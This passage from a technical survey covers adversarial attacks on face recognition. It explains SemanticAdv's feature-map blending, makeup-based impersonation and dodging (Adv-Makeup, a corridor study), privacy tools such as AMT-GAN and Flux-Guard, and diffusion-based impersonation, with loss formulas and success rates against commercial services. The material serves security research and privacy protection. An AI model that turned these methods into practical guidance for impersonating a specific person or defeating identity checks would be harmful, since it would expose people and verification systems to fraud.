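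Smoothing can also protect a system that compares two pictures, a task closer to verification than picking one person from a list of ten. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that help to find altered copies of a known image. The registered picture stays fixed, and the attacker may change only the submitted one. The certificate guarantees that a match remains a match for changes within the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For faces, the equivalent would be a guarantee against dodging, but only for changes that are small in L2 distance.

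## Editing one facial attribute at a time: SemanticAdv

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked verification systems, so their edited faces had to pass an acceptance threshold, unlike Kakizaki and Yoshida's.

SemanticAdv, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2020, also uses StarGAN but does not change the generator's weights. For each photograph, the generator makes a copy with one attribute changed, such as blond hair instead of black. The attacker then searches for a blend of the original and the copy that the face recognition network matches to the target.

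### Blending two feature maps

The generator has two halves. An encoder turns the photograph x and an attribute label c into a feature map, a stack of grids of numbers describing what is where in the picture. A decoder turns the feature map back into a picture. Qiu and colleagues run the encoder once with the original label c and once with the new label c_new, then mix the results:

f_mix = β ⊙ G_enc(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ G_enc(x, c_new)
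x_adv = G_dec(f_mix)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two tensors entry by entry. β is a tensor of weights between 0 and 1 with the same shape as the feature map, so each number in the map has its own weight. If a number is 2 in the original's map and 5 in the blond copy's, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25. If it is 2 in both maps, the result is 2 whatever the weight, so the blend can differ from the original's map only where the edit changed it.

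StarGAN does not return exactly the same photograph even when the label stays the same, so Qiu and colleagues first adjust the input until the generator's output matches the original.

To find β, the attack minimises

L = max( κ, Φ(x_adv, x_tgt) ) + λ · L_smooth(β)

Φ is the distance between the embeddings of the blended picture and the target's photograph, and κ is the distance the attacker wants to reach. Once Φ has fallen to κ, the first term stays constant, so the search does not bring the two faces any closer. The second term is

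L_smooth = Σ ‖β_{h+1,w} − β_{h,w}‖² + Σ ‖β_{h,w+1} − β_{h,w}‖²

where h and w are the row and column of a position in the feature map. It penalises weights that change abruptly from one position to the next and so favours even patches over speckle. The search takes up to 200 or 500 steps per picture, depending on the setting, and needs the weights of both networks.

### Changing only the attribute label

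A simpler attack would blend the two labels instead of the two feature maps:

c_mix = α · c + (1 − α) · c_new

The attacker can then adjust only one number, α, which controls how blond the hair becomes. Qiu and colleagues tried this restricted attack on four face recognition networks and succeeded in only 0.08 to 0.31% of cases. Full edits without any blending did no better. New hair or glasses alone therefore almost never made a network identify one person as a chosen other person, and the attack's success comes from the choice of weights in β.

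In a version of the attack for street scenes, the feature map has 16 by 16 positions with 1,024 numbers each, so β has 262,144 weights, more than the picture's 196,608 colour values. The attacker therefore has more numbers to adjust than in a noise attack, although the edit and the smoothness term restrict what they can do. The success rate also depends on which layer is blended. With a strict threshold, blending just before the decoder starts to enlarge the picture succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% at the earliest layer tested and 73.5% at the latest.

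Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, had more success with attributes alone, but on an easier task. They attacked a small network that labels faces as male or female, and any wrong answer counted as a success. One of their generators was a Fader Network, whose encoder learns to describe a face without an attribute such as eyeglasses. The decoder then puts the attribute back according to a number that works like a slider. The attack adjusts the sliders to minimise the same misclassification loss as ReColorAdv. On 500 test images, this reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 99.7% to 52% with the eyeglasses slider, 35% with age and 14% with nose shape. With three sliders at once, accuracy fell to 1–3%.

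The sliders could run from −3 to 3, although ordinary values lie between 0 and 1, so some faces may have had exaggerated features. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether people found the results natural. They noted that the classifier still labelled some badly distorted faces correctly.

With AttGAN, another attribute editor, the classifier's accuracy was 70.4% when the attack adjusted five attributes and 39.4% when it adjusted six. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra attribute. But the five-attribute attack's search had probably got stuck, because picking the worst of ten random settings of the same five attributes reduced accuracy to 32.8%.

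They also compared their attack with noise attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a limit that loose, an attacker could replace nearly the whole picture. One iterative noise attack still left the classifier with 26.2% accuracy, which suggests they had tuned it poorly. The Carlini–Wagner noise attack reduced accuracy to zero.

For a simplified linear classifier, Joshi and colleagues proved that the error rate under attack is at most

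exp( −(m − k·C·ε)² / 2σ² )

Here k is the number of attributes, m measures how well the classifier separates the two classes, C depends on the classifier and the directions of the edits, ε is the largest pixel change and σ is the spread of the data. The formula holds when m is at least k·C·ε. The upper limit on the damage is smaller with fewer attributes, but this doesn't prove that adding attributes makes an attack stronger.

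### Success rates at three thresholds

Qiu and colleagues took 1,280 people from CelebA and gave each one a target. They attacked each photograph 17 times, editing a different attribute each time, mostly expressions and hair colours. This produced 21,760 attacked pictures for each network and threshold. The networks were ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, each trained once with the ordinary softmax loss and once with a cosine loss, which requires a margin between different people's embeddings.

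For the softmax version of ResNet-101, a distance limit of 1.24 gives a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, and a limit of 0.60 gives 1 in 10,000. If an attacked photograph were at a distance of 0.9 from the target's, the system would accept it as the target under the first limit but reject it under the second. Whether a researcher reports the attack as a success therefore depends on which limit they test.

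(Qiu and colleagues call their measure a normalised L2 distance, but it is probably the squared distance, as in FaceNet. One of the cosine networks has a limit of 1.47. The embeddings of unrelated faces are usually about a right angle apart, or 1.41 in plain distance, so with plain distances this network would accept most strangers.)

The table gives the white-box results for the same ResNet-101, in percent. Qiu and colleagues reran the attack for each column, with κ set to that column's limit.

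| | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | 1.24 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 98.8 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Attack success, average over attributes | 99.3 | 97.4 | 76.6 |
| At least one attribute succeeds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All 17 attributes succeed | 94.0 | 79.1 | 19.8 |

Tightening the threshold lowers the attack's average success rate by 23 points and makes the network less accurate on ordinary pairs, but an attacker who can try all 17 attributes still always succeeds. The two cosine networks recognised ordinary faces about as well as the softmax networks but were easier to attack at the strictest threshold, with average success rates of 95.6% and 91.1%. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time on all four networks, so for an attacker who has the weights, SemanticAdv does not succeed more often than adding noise.

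### Which attributes work best

At the looser threshold, almost all attributes succeeded nearly every time. At the 1-in-10,000 threshold, pale skin and eyeglasses remained among the most effective, while a slightly open mouth and arched eyebrows succeeded less than half the time. Qiu and colleagues found that changing colour or the whole face generally worked better than changing a local shape, such as the mouth. They conclude that the networks have learned to handle local shapes more robustly than colours.

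The ranking may depend on the generator as much as on the face recognition network. β has an effect only where the two feature maps differ, so the attacker can alter the image more with an edit that changes the whole face than with one that changes the eyebrows.

A test on a different kind of network fits this second explanation. Qiu and colleagues also attacked a landmark detector, which marks 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. They tried to make it mark points as if the eyes were rotated by 90 degrees. Before the attack, the average distance between the detected positions and the false ones was 28.0% of the face's size. The attack reduced this to 8.6% with eyeglasses and 10.7% with pale skin, but only to 23.4% with arched eyebrows. Eyeglasses and pale skin had also worked best against face recognition networks, and arched eyebrows had done poorly there too.

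### Transfer between networks

Qiu and colleagues measured transfer by testing the pictures that had fooled one network on the other three. The table gives the percentage of pictures made using the softmax ResNet-101 that also fooled each of the others. The headings give the false accept rate the attacker aimed for, then the rate used in the test.

| Network tested | 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 10,000 |
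|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 10.8 | 86.2 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 20.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 23.6 | 88.8 | 0.0 |

The last two columns use pictures made with the same goal, but the success rate falls from more than 80% to almost nothing when the test becomes stricter. The search stops reducing the distance between the faces once it reaches the goal, κ, so a picture that only just passes on one network will usually fail on another with an equally strict limit. A picture made to reach 0.60 has a wide margin for error if the other network accepts much larger distances. Transfer rates such as 88.8% or 0% are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also give both thresholds.

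At matching goals, SemanticAdv transferred better than noise. In the middle column, Carlini–Wagner images succeeded 53.0 to 61.7% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also added Carlini–Wagner noise to ordinary StarGAN edits, which succeeded 57.0 to 69.5% of the time. Blending the feature maps therefore improves transfer more than combining an edit with noise does. But all four networks were trained on MS-Celeb-1M and have similar designs, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

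### Face++ and AliYun

Commercial services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither their design nor their training data. Qiu and colleagues made attack pictures using ResNet-101 and submitted them to two online face verification services, Face++ and AliYun. The attack was query-free, meaning they did not use the services' answers to improve the pictures. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures that each service matched to the target.

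| Picture submitted | Face++, 1 in 1,000 | Face++, 1 in 10,000 | AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | AliYun, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary StarGAN edit | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SemanticAdv, κ = 1.24 | 20.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| SemanticAdv, κ = 0.60 | 58.3 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 10.5 |
| SemanticAdv, κ = 0.30 | 67.7 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| StarGAN edit plus Carlini–Wagner noise | 47.5 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
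| Best noise attack | 56.1 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 18.0 |

The paper's headline success rate of 67.7% is for Face++ at its looser threshold. The attacker was aiming for a distance of 0.30, half the limit at ResNet-101's strictest setting. The same pictures succeeded only 19.5% of the time against AliYun at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. Microsoft's Azure service did not publish thresholds for particular false accept rates, so Qiu and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a match. SemanticAdv succeeded 15.6% of the time on Azure, and the best noise attack 12.0%.

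The percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 pairs per service. At that size, SemanticAdv's lead over the best noise attack is about 23 pairs on Face++ at the looser threshold but only about three on AliYun at the stricter one. Face++ also accepted about four of the untouched pairs, though its stated rate of 1 in 1,000 would imply fewer than one. The faces in some pairs may have looked alike, or the stated rate may not hold for these photographs.

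The services may have changed their models since 2019. In a more recent test with synthetic faces, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of over 93% against Amazon's CompareFaces at its default threshold.

### The cost in appearance

Qiu and colleagues also showed 77 participants original and attacked versions of pictures from this test, side by side for two seconds, and asked which looked more reasonable. A rate of 50% would mean no preference. With κ at 0.30, participants chose the SemanticAdv picture over the original in 39.1% of trials and the Carlini–Wagner picture over the original in 30.3%. With κ at 1.24, they chose the SemanticAdv picture in 45.4%.

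The pictures that fooled Face++ most often therefore also looked less like unedited photos. The more convincing ones fooled it only 20.0% of the time at the looser threshold. The study also didn't test whether the edited face still looked like the same person. This matters for impersonation, because an attack that moves a face's embedding towards the target's may also make the face look more like the target.

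### Filters, detection and adversarial training

Qiu and colleagues tried three filters: reducing each colour channel to 4 bits, blurring with a 3-by-3 window, and JPEG compression. More of the SemanticAdv pictures than the Carlini–Wagner ones still fooled the network after filtering.

This also helps to show whether the visible edit or faint noise causes the error. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that such filters greatly weakened DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based face attack, and concluded that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise alongside its visible edits. The study did not test SemanticAdv, whose resistance to filters suggests that it depends less on faint noise than the Carlini–Wagner attack does, but does not rule such noise out.

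The fourth defence, AMI, is a detector that checks for mismatches between a network's output and the facial features the network responds to. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary pictures, it caught 8% of the SemanticAdv pictures and 12% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. Flagging pictures at random at the same rate would have caught 10% of each, so the detector was essentially useless against both attacks in this test.

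Qiu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to identify ten people, using pictures altered by noise of up to 8 out of 255. It correctly identified 86.7% of untouched pictures, 46.7% under a noise attack and 10% under SemanticAdv. These percentages fit a test set of 30 pictures, so 10% would be three pictures. The gap between the two attacks is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are not reliable. Training on noise gave little protection against SemanticAdv, as with the large colour shifts.

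### Hiding a pedestrian

The same method works on street scenes if the generator takes a map marking which areas are road, car, person and so on, instead of a list of facial attributes. Qiu and colleagues inserted a car next to a pedestrian and optimised the blend of the feature maps from before and after the change. In one example, a segmentation network then failed to mark the pedestrian, who was still visible. In another, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. They give no success rate for these attacks, so the examples show only that such errors are possible.

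### Later attribute attacks

SemanticAdv tries its attributes one at a time, without predicting which will suit a particular face. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) edits several attributes at once with StyleGAN, a newer face generator, and chooses them to balance how well the attack transfers against how visible the edits are. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) keeps StarGAN but predicts which attributes matter most for each face and changes those first. Both papers report better transfer than earlier methods.

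BoundStyle, an attack that Shapira and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the code from which StyleGAN3 generates a face, within a limit on the size of the change. It does not need a list of attributes, and the altered faces can differ in age, pose and lighting. The attacker wants to avoid recognition rather than impersonate someone. At a medium limit, the attack reduced a ResNet's rate of correct matches on one collection of faces from 99.1% to 70.8%. Shapira and colleagues knew of no established defence against general attacks of this kind, so they trained the network on faces altered by a fast version of BoundStyle. This training raised the rate under attack to 84.3%.

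They set the false accept rate at 1 in 100, ten times the highest rate Qiu and colleagues tested. The higher rate makes dodging harder but would make impersonation easier.

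## Makeup as the disguise: impersonation and hiding photographs from face search

Makeup is one of the few edits covered so far that a person can put on and wash off. It is common, it covers only part of the face, and people expect it to change from day to day, so an attacker can alter the colours around someone's eyes without making a guard suspicious. Earlier physical disguises used patterned spectacle frames or stickers on hats. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) argue that these look odd and that people often have to take off hats and glasses for an identity check.

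### Eye shadow that impersonates: Adv-Makeup

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, trained a generator to paint eye shadow that makes a recogniser misidentify the wearer as a chosen person. They picked the eyes because eye makeup is the most common everyday change to a face and recognisers rely on that area to tell people apart.

The generator receives only the region around the eyes and adds eye shadow to it, while a discriminator compares the result with images of eyes wearing real makeup. Pasting the region back into the photograph would leave a visible seam, so the training includes a blending loss. This loss encourages the changes in brightness and colour between neighbouring pixels to match the original photograph outside the eye region and the painted version inside it. The absolute colours can still shift, so the eye shadow can take on the surrounding skin tone and the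 edge disappears. Two smaller losses keep the content and texture of the patch close to those of the face.

The attack loss for a recogniser F is

T = 1 − cos( F(target), F(made-up face) )

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Yin and colleagues wanted the makeup to work on recognisers they had not trained against, so they borrowed a technique from meta-learning. Suppose the attacker has three recognisers, A, B and C. In each round, two of them, say A and B, serve for training and C for testing. The attacker takes a trial step that improves the generator's weights θ against A,

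θ′ = θ − α · ∇T_A(θ)

and then measures how well the adjusted generator fools C. After doing the same for B, the attacker updates the real weights to reduce all of these losses together. A change that helps against A but not against C counts for less, which should favour makeup that works on recognisers in general.

Yin and colleagues tested this on FaceNet and three other networks, using three for training and the fourth as the black box. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pairs that the unseen network accepted as the target. The first number is for LFW, a collection of mostly low-quality web photographs, and the second is for a makeup research collection of good frontal portraits.

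| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative noise around the eyes | 4.7 / 13.4 | 16.2 / 40.5 | 2.3 / 9.9 | 14.6 / 51.7 |
| Sticker on a hat | 3.7 / 8.0 | 15.7 / 34.2 | 2.8 / 12.2 | 20.4 / 41.4 |
| Adv-Makeup without meta-learning | 5.2 / 21.4 | 15.9 / 56.2 | 5.1 / 32.6 | 19.6 / 61.6 |
| Adv-Makeup | 7.6 / 23.3 | 17.2 / 59.1 | 6.0 / 33.2 | 22.0 / 63.7 |

Meta-learning added between half a point and three points, so most of the advantage over noise comes from the rest of the method. The attack failed on most LFW pairs, even though the thresholds correspond to a loose false accept rate of 1 in 100.

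Adv-Makeup did much worse in a later test by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), who reported in *Protecting Facial Privacy* on the same makeup collection with four targets instead of ten. It fooled IRSE50 29.6% of the time and FaceNet 1.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% and 0.6% for untouched photographs. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and some targets are easier than others, but a fall from 33% to 1% on FaceNet suggests that the original results depended heavily on the set-up.

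For the physical test, Yin and colleagues printed the eye shadow as temporary tattoos and stuck them around the eyes of 20 people, balanced by sex and age. They submitted photographs to the face verification services of Face++ and Microsoft, with 20 targets from the makeup collection. At every confidence threshold they plotted, the tattoos succeeded more often than adversarial hats or glasses. Their pictures also show the attack working better than other attacks when the head turns, though these are individual examples. Guetta and colleagues think the tattoos would be obvious to anyone nearby.

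### Twenty people in a corridor

Guetta and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and NEC, used ordinary cosmetics and chose an easier goal, dodging.

For each participant, the researchers started with a frontal photograph and a copy of FaceNet. They computed which parts of the face most affected the photograph's distance from the person's other photographs and from a stranger's, and showed these parts in a heatmap. Someone then added makeup to the most important part with YouCam Makeup, a virtual makeup program. If FaceNet still recognised the person, the researchers repeated both steps. They allowed only everyday makeup, such as eye shadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and eyebrow shaping, in everyday colours. Finally, a makeup artist copied the makeup from the finished picture onto the participant's face.

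The ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor three times, once without makeup, once with the computed makeup and once with random makeup. Two cameras filmed them from different angles and in different light. The recogniser was an ArcFace model that the attack had not used. Its gallery held two photographs of each participant, along with everyone in LFW. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the system recognised the person, counting only frames in which it found a face.

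| | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.6 | 31.7 | 0.9 |
| Men | 52.5 | 35.8 | 1.5 |
| All | 47.6 | 33.7 | 1.2 |

The random makeup makes this a good experiment because it separates the effect of placement from the effect of wearing makeup at all. Random makeup lowered recognition by about 14 points, and putting makeup in the computed places lowered it by another 32. The random makeup scored slightly higher on a measure of colourfulness (2.85 against 2.64), so its weaker effect was not due to fainter makeup. Guetta and colleagues set the system to raise an alarm after seven recognised frames. In a walk with 100 usable frames, the system would recognise someone wearing the computed makeup in about one, which is too few to raise the alarm.

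Random makeup reduced one woman's recognition rate from 34.7% to 4.4% but raised another's from 49.5% to 54.5%. The study tested 20 young adults, with one walk per condition and one target model, so its rates can't be generalised to the public. Its claim that the makeup looks natural is based on the choice of colours and techniques and was not tested with observers.

### Printing, light and pose

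An attack computed on an image file has to work on camera even though printers and makeup artists reproduce its colours only approximately, room light shifts them again, and a turned head hides part of the pattern. Guetta and colleagues note that this makes small perturbations very hard to carry over to a real face. Contouring and eye shadow cover wider areas with smoother colour, so they should lose less in the transfer. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes another attack in which makeup artists applied the computed makeup by hand.

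The corridor results also show how much camera conditions alone matter. When Guetta and colleagues added random makeup to the digital portraits, the system still identified every participant, but when the same people wore random makeup in the corridor, it recognised them in only a third of the video frames. Poor light and awkward angles push a face's embedding away from that of the stored photograph, which helps anyone who wants to go unrecognised. They don't help an impersonator, whose embedding has to land near one particular person's, because random disturbances will usually move it away. The 1.2% is therefore little evidence of whether worn makeup could get someone through a gate as another person.

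Adversarial relighting changes the light that reaches a face, whereas makeup changes the share of that light the skin reflects. Multiplying the two gives the skin's approximate brightness. If a cheek reflects 60% of the light, halving the light on that side lowers its brightness from 0.6 to 0.3, as a dark powder might. An attacker editing a photograph can try different directions and strengths of simulated light until the recogniser makes a mistake, and shadows are as ordinary in photographs as makeup. Relighting is harder to use in front of a fixed camera, because people can choose their makeup but usually can't control the lamps.

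### Makeup to protect photographs

The same methods can help people who post pictures of themselves but do not want a face search engine to identify them. In this case, the person in the photograph is the attacker in the technical sense, and the search company is the target. Hu and colleagues built AMT-GAN for this purpose in 2022. They rejected attribute edits such as SemanticAdv because these can turn a closed mouth into an open one, which few people want in their own pictures.

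AMT-GAN copies the makeup from a reference photograph onto the user's photograph. As in StarGAN, the training checks that the generator can undo its edit and recover the original. Hu and colleagues found that the attack interferes with this check, because the edited face is an adversarial example and may fool the generator too, so that it fails to restore the original. They therefore added a second network, H, which removes the adversarial part and leaves the makeup, and ran the check on H's output. The attack loss pulls the face's embedding towards a chosen target's in three recognisers at once. Training also applies random resizing and noise so that the effect does not depend on exact pixels.

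On 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, AMT-GAN's success rate against the unseen network ranged from 16.6% on FaceNet to 77.0% on IRSE50. TIP-IM, a noise-based method, did better on FaceNet (40.7%). For AMT-GAN's images, the average confidence that the user was the target was 64.6 on Face++, slightly above TIP-IM's 62.0, and 53.5 on Aliyun, where the next best method reached 32.4.

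Later systems replaced the reference photograph with a text prompt or changed the generator. *CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad et al., 2023) searches the internal codes of a pretrained face generator, using a text prompt to describe the makeup and a penalty to keep the person recognisable to people. *DiffAM* (2024) uses a diffusion model and first learns to remove makeup. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with descriptions, to measure the difference between a face with makeup and the same face without it. This difference guides the edit more precisely than a text prompt alone. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) also uses text to guide the makeup, and *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) changes the face's emotional expression.

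### Flux-Guard

Many people now edit their portraits with generative tools before posting them, but a search engine can usually still recognise the face. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the edit the user asks for, such as lipstick, glasses or purple-red hair, and adds protection against face search in the same process.

In the threat model, a user posts an edited photograph and an unauthorised company runs a face recogniser on it, for either verification or identification. The user doesn't know which recogniser the company uses and can't query it, but can develop the edit on other recognisers. The photograph should still look natural to people and be recognisable as the same person.

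Flux-Guard uses FLUX.1-dev, a public text-to-image model, without changing its weights. It first runs the photograph backwards through the model to a noisy starting point and records the path. It then generates the edited picture in 25 steps:

1. For the first five steps, it reuses internal values from the recorded path, which preserves the layout of the face.
2. Up to step 20, a mask M marks the area to edit. At each step the model predicts a direction of change v for the whole image, and Flux-Guard uses M · v_new + (1 − M) · v_recorded. The lips follow the prompt, for example, while everything else returns to the original.
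3. In the last five steps, it adjusts the image's internal code to bring the face's embedding closer to a target's in three recognisers, with ten small updates per step.

The last stage minimises

L = w · L_id + 0.5 · L_perc

L_id is one minus the average cosine similarity to the target. L_perc measures how different the picture looks to an image network from the same edit without the attack. The weight w depends on the current value p of L_perc:

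w = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + exp(20 · (p − 0.3)))

When p is 0.1, w is about 0.98 and the attack runs at nearly full strength. w falls to about half that when p is 0.3, and to 0.07 when p is 0.5, so the updates then mostly repair the picture. The success rate on FaceNet was 62.9% with this adjustment and 46.5% without it.

The table compares the makeup methods with Flux-Guard, using results reported by Wang and colleagues. Each number is an average over four recognisers, each unseen by the method when tested. The verification columns give the percentage of pictures accepted as the target at a false accept rate of 1 in 100. The identification columns show how often the target ranked first or in the top five. The gallery for identification contained 500 pictures of the users and four targets.

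| Method | Verification, CelebA-HQ | Verification, makeup collection | Target first | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 10.4 | 2.8 | – | – |
| AMT-GAN | 44.8 | 60.8 | – | – |
| CLIP2Protect | 61.9 | 50.6 | 21.4 | 53.4 |
| DiffAM | 75.9 | 70.2 | 33.0 | 69.9 |
| Flux-Guard | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 | 86.0 |

The next-best method, a diffusion method called EFPP, reached 78.2% and 73.5% in verification and put the target first in 42.6% of searches. Flux-Guard's results varied widely between recognisers. It put the target first in 82.4% of searches with MobileFace but only 26.3% with FaceNet.

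These numbers measure impersonation, which is not quite the same as protection. L_id pulls the face towards the target but does not push it away from its owner. IRSE50 accepts any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.241. If a protected picture scores 0.30 with the target and 0.50 with the owner, the attack counts as a success, yet the recogniser would still match the picture to the owner. The top-five column has the same problem, since the owner could be first on the list. The 58.5% is the most relevant figure for privacy because it covers only cases where the target, and therefore not the owner, comes first. Even then, an investigator looking through the list might find the owner in second place.

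On MobileFace, 23.1% of the untouched CelebA-HQ photographs passed as the target, although the threshold should let through about 1% of strangers. The four targets may resemble many of the people in the collection, or the threshold may not suit these pictures. Either way, the attack's 99.5% success rate on MobileFace includes photographs that would have passed without it.

### A posted photograph cannot be changed

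In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach because the user has to act first. A user alters a picture once and posts it, but a company that copies the picture can keep it for years and choose its recogniser later. The alteration therefore fails if any model the company ever uses can resist it.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that protect photographs by adding faint noise. In their set-up, a company collects a user's protected pictures as references and later tries to identify an ordinary picture of the same person, perhaps from a security camera. The tools are meant to give the references misleading embeddings, so that the new picture matches somebody else. The researchers used photographs of 530 celebrities and treated 20 of them, one at a time, as users who had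 protected all their posted pictures.

A standard recogniser misidentified users protected by the tools in 55 to 77% of cases, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The company could then respond in two ways.

Because anyone can run Fawkes and LowKey, a face-search company can apply them to public photographs and retrain its model to give the protected and original versions similar embeddings. After this retraining, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The company can also train a detector for protected pictures, and one such detector found them with 99.8% precision and recall.

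A face search company could also wait for a newer recognition model that the protection doesn't fool. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the recogniser it was designed against but failed on MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP adapted to faces. Updating the tool doesn't protect pictures that have already been collected. When half of a user's pictures had the original Fawkes protection and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the recogniser the new version was built to fool.

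The percentages apply to faint noise, not makeup, but the argument about timing applies to any posted picture. Hu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both published their code, so a company could produce its own training pairs. AMT-GAN also includes a network, H, designed to remove the adversarial effect and keep the makeup. Hu and colleagues use H only for training, but it shows that a suitable cleaning network is possible, at least for someone who can train it alongside the generator.

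Hu and colleagues distinguish their method, AMT-GAN, from tools like Fawkes, which depend on getting altered pictures into the company's collection and fail against a recogniser that works only from clean references. AMT-GAN aims to make the posted picture itself unsearchable, whatever the company has on file. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that the advantage shifts to the person when they change their appearance at the moment of recognition, because the company has already committed to a model and the person can adapt. This applies to the people in the corridor, who could wear different makeup the next day, but less well to a posted photograph, which the company can save and search again with a better model.

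Another reply, proposed in *FoggySight* (2020), is for users to alter photographs to protect one another, which could help people who already have unprotected pictures online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that a company can choose to use only pictures posted before such tools existed. They also consider giving each user a secret random variation, so that training on one person's protected pictures would not help with another's. Nobody had built such a scheme, and it would still fail against a company that waited. They conclude that people need laws against this use of face recognition, and that the tools may do harm by persuading cautious people to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

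The newest evidence answers only part of the objection. Wang and colleagues put protected pictures through JPEG compression, two smoothing filters and DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it along with any adversarial pattern. Flux-Guard kept the highest success rate of the methods they compared under all four treatments. But none of the treatments had been trained on Flux-Guard's pictures, and training on protected pictures is the response Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found so effective. The main tests also use the same four recognisers, with the same thresholds, as Yin and colleagues used in 2021. Only Face++ and Aliyun are potentially newer, and Wang and colleagues report their average confidence scores, not the share of pictures that escaped identification. It therefore remains largely untested whether a photograph protected in 2026 would fool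 a recogniser from the same year or a later one.

### Whose faces the makeup suits

Makeup generators learn from datasets that underrepresent some groups. Hu and colleagues attribute AMT-GAN's stronger attacks and better-looking results on women to the sex imbalance in its training set. Guetta and colleagues describe YMU and VMU, two older datasets for studying makeup and face recognition, as consisting of Caucasian women. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) argue in *Adv-TGD* that text prompts reduce the dependence on makeup datasets, but that CLIP2Protect still inherits biases and limited cultural diversity from its face generator, StyleGAN. Their own diffusion-based impersonation attack does not use makeup.

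Better data would not solve a further problem for men who do not wear makeup. Eye shadow makes a good disguise because it is ordinary, but on these men it may be the first thing friends notice in a photograph. The corridor study avoided this by using everyday contouring in shades of brown, and its computed makeup worked almost as well on men as on women. Guetta and colleagues balanced their participants and reported their results by sex, but not by skin tone. The same colour of powder produces a different contrast on light and dark skin, so skin tone could affect both how well the attack works and how natural it looks. If a protection tool's average success rate comes mostly from light-skinned women, the tool may protect everyone else less well than that average suggests.

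## Editing faces with diffusion models: impersonation attacks of 2025 and 2026

DiffAM and Flux-Guard use diffusion models to add makeup or make another edit the user requests. Other diffusion attacks let the whole face change in whatever way makes a recogniser accept it as the target. This raises the success rate, but the result is less certain to look like the person in the original photograph.

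### How an attack steers a diffusion model

Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. For a picture of 768 by 768 pixels, the latent has 96 by 96 positions with four numbers each, about a fiftieth as many numbers as the picture. The attack first adds noise to the latent z:

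z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises. The denoising network makes a prediction ε̂ of the noise, which gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

If α_t is 0.25, a latent value is 2 and its noise is 1, the noisy value is 1.87. The second formula returns 2 if the network predicts the noise correctly, but 2.35 if it predicts 0.8. An attacker can therefore change the finished picture by slightly altering either the noisy latent or the network's prediction. To find a useful change, the attack decodes ẑ₀ into a picture, measures its similarity to the target with several substitute recognisers, and backpropagates the result.

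*Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added this gradient to the latent at every denoising step. The model received the source's eyes, nose and mouth as a fixed input, so most of the changes appeared in the hair, ears and background. Starting from a noisier copy raised the success rate on FaceNet from 36.8% to 46.6% but altered the picture much more.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffAIM, which steers only the last 20 of 100 denoising steps. The early steps set the layout of the face, and the later ones add details around the eyes and nose, which matter most for recognition. Steering from the start made the attack succeed more often but distorted the faces. *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) generates a new portrait of the user in a setting described by a prompt, and feeds features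 of the target's face directly into the denoising network.

The two attacks from 2026 change the network instead of the latent.

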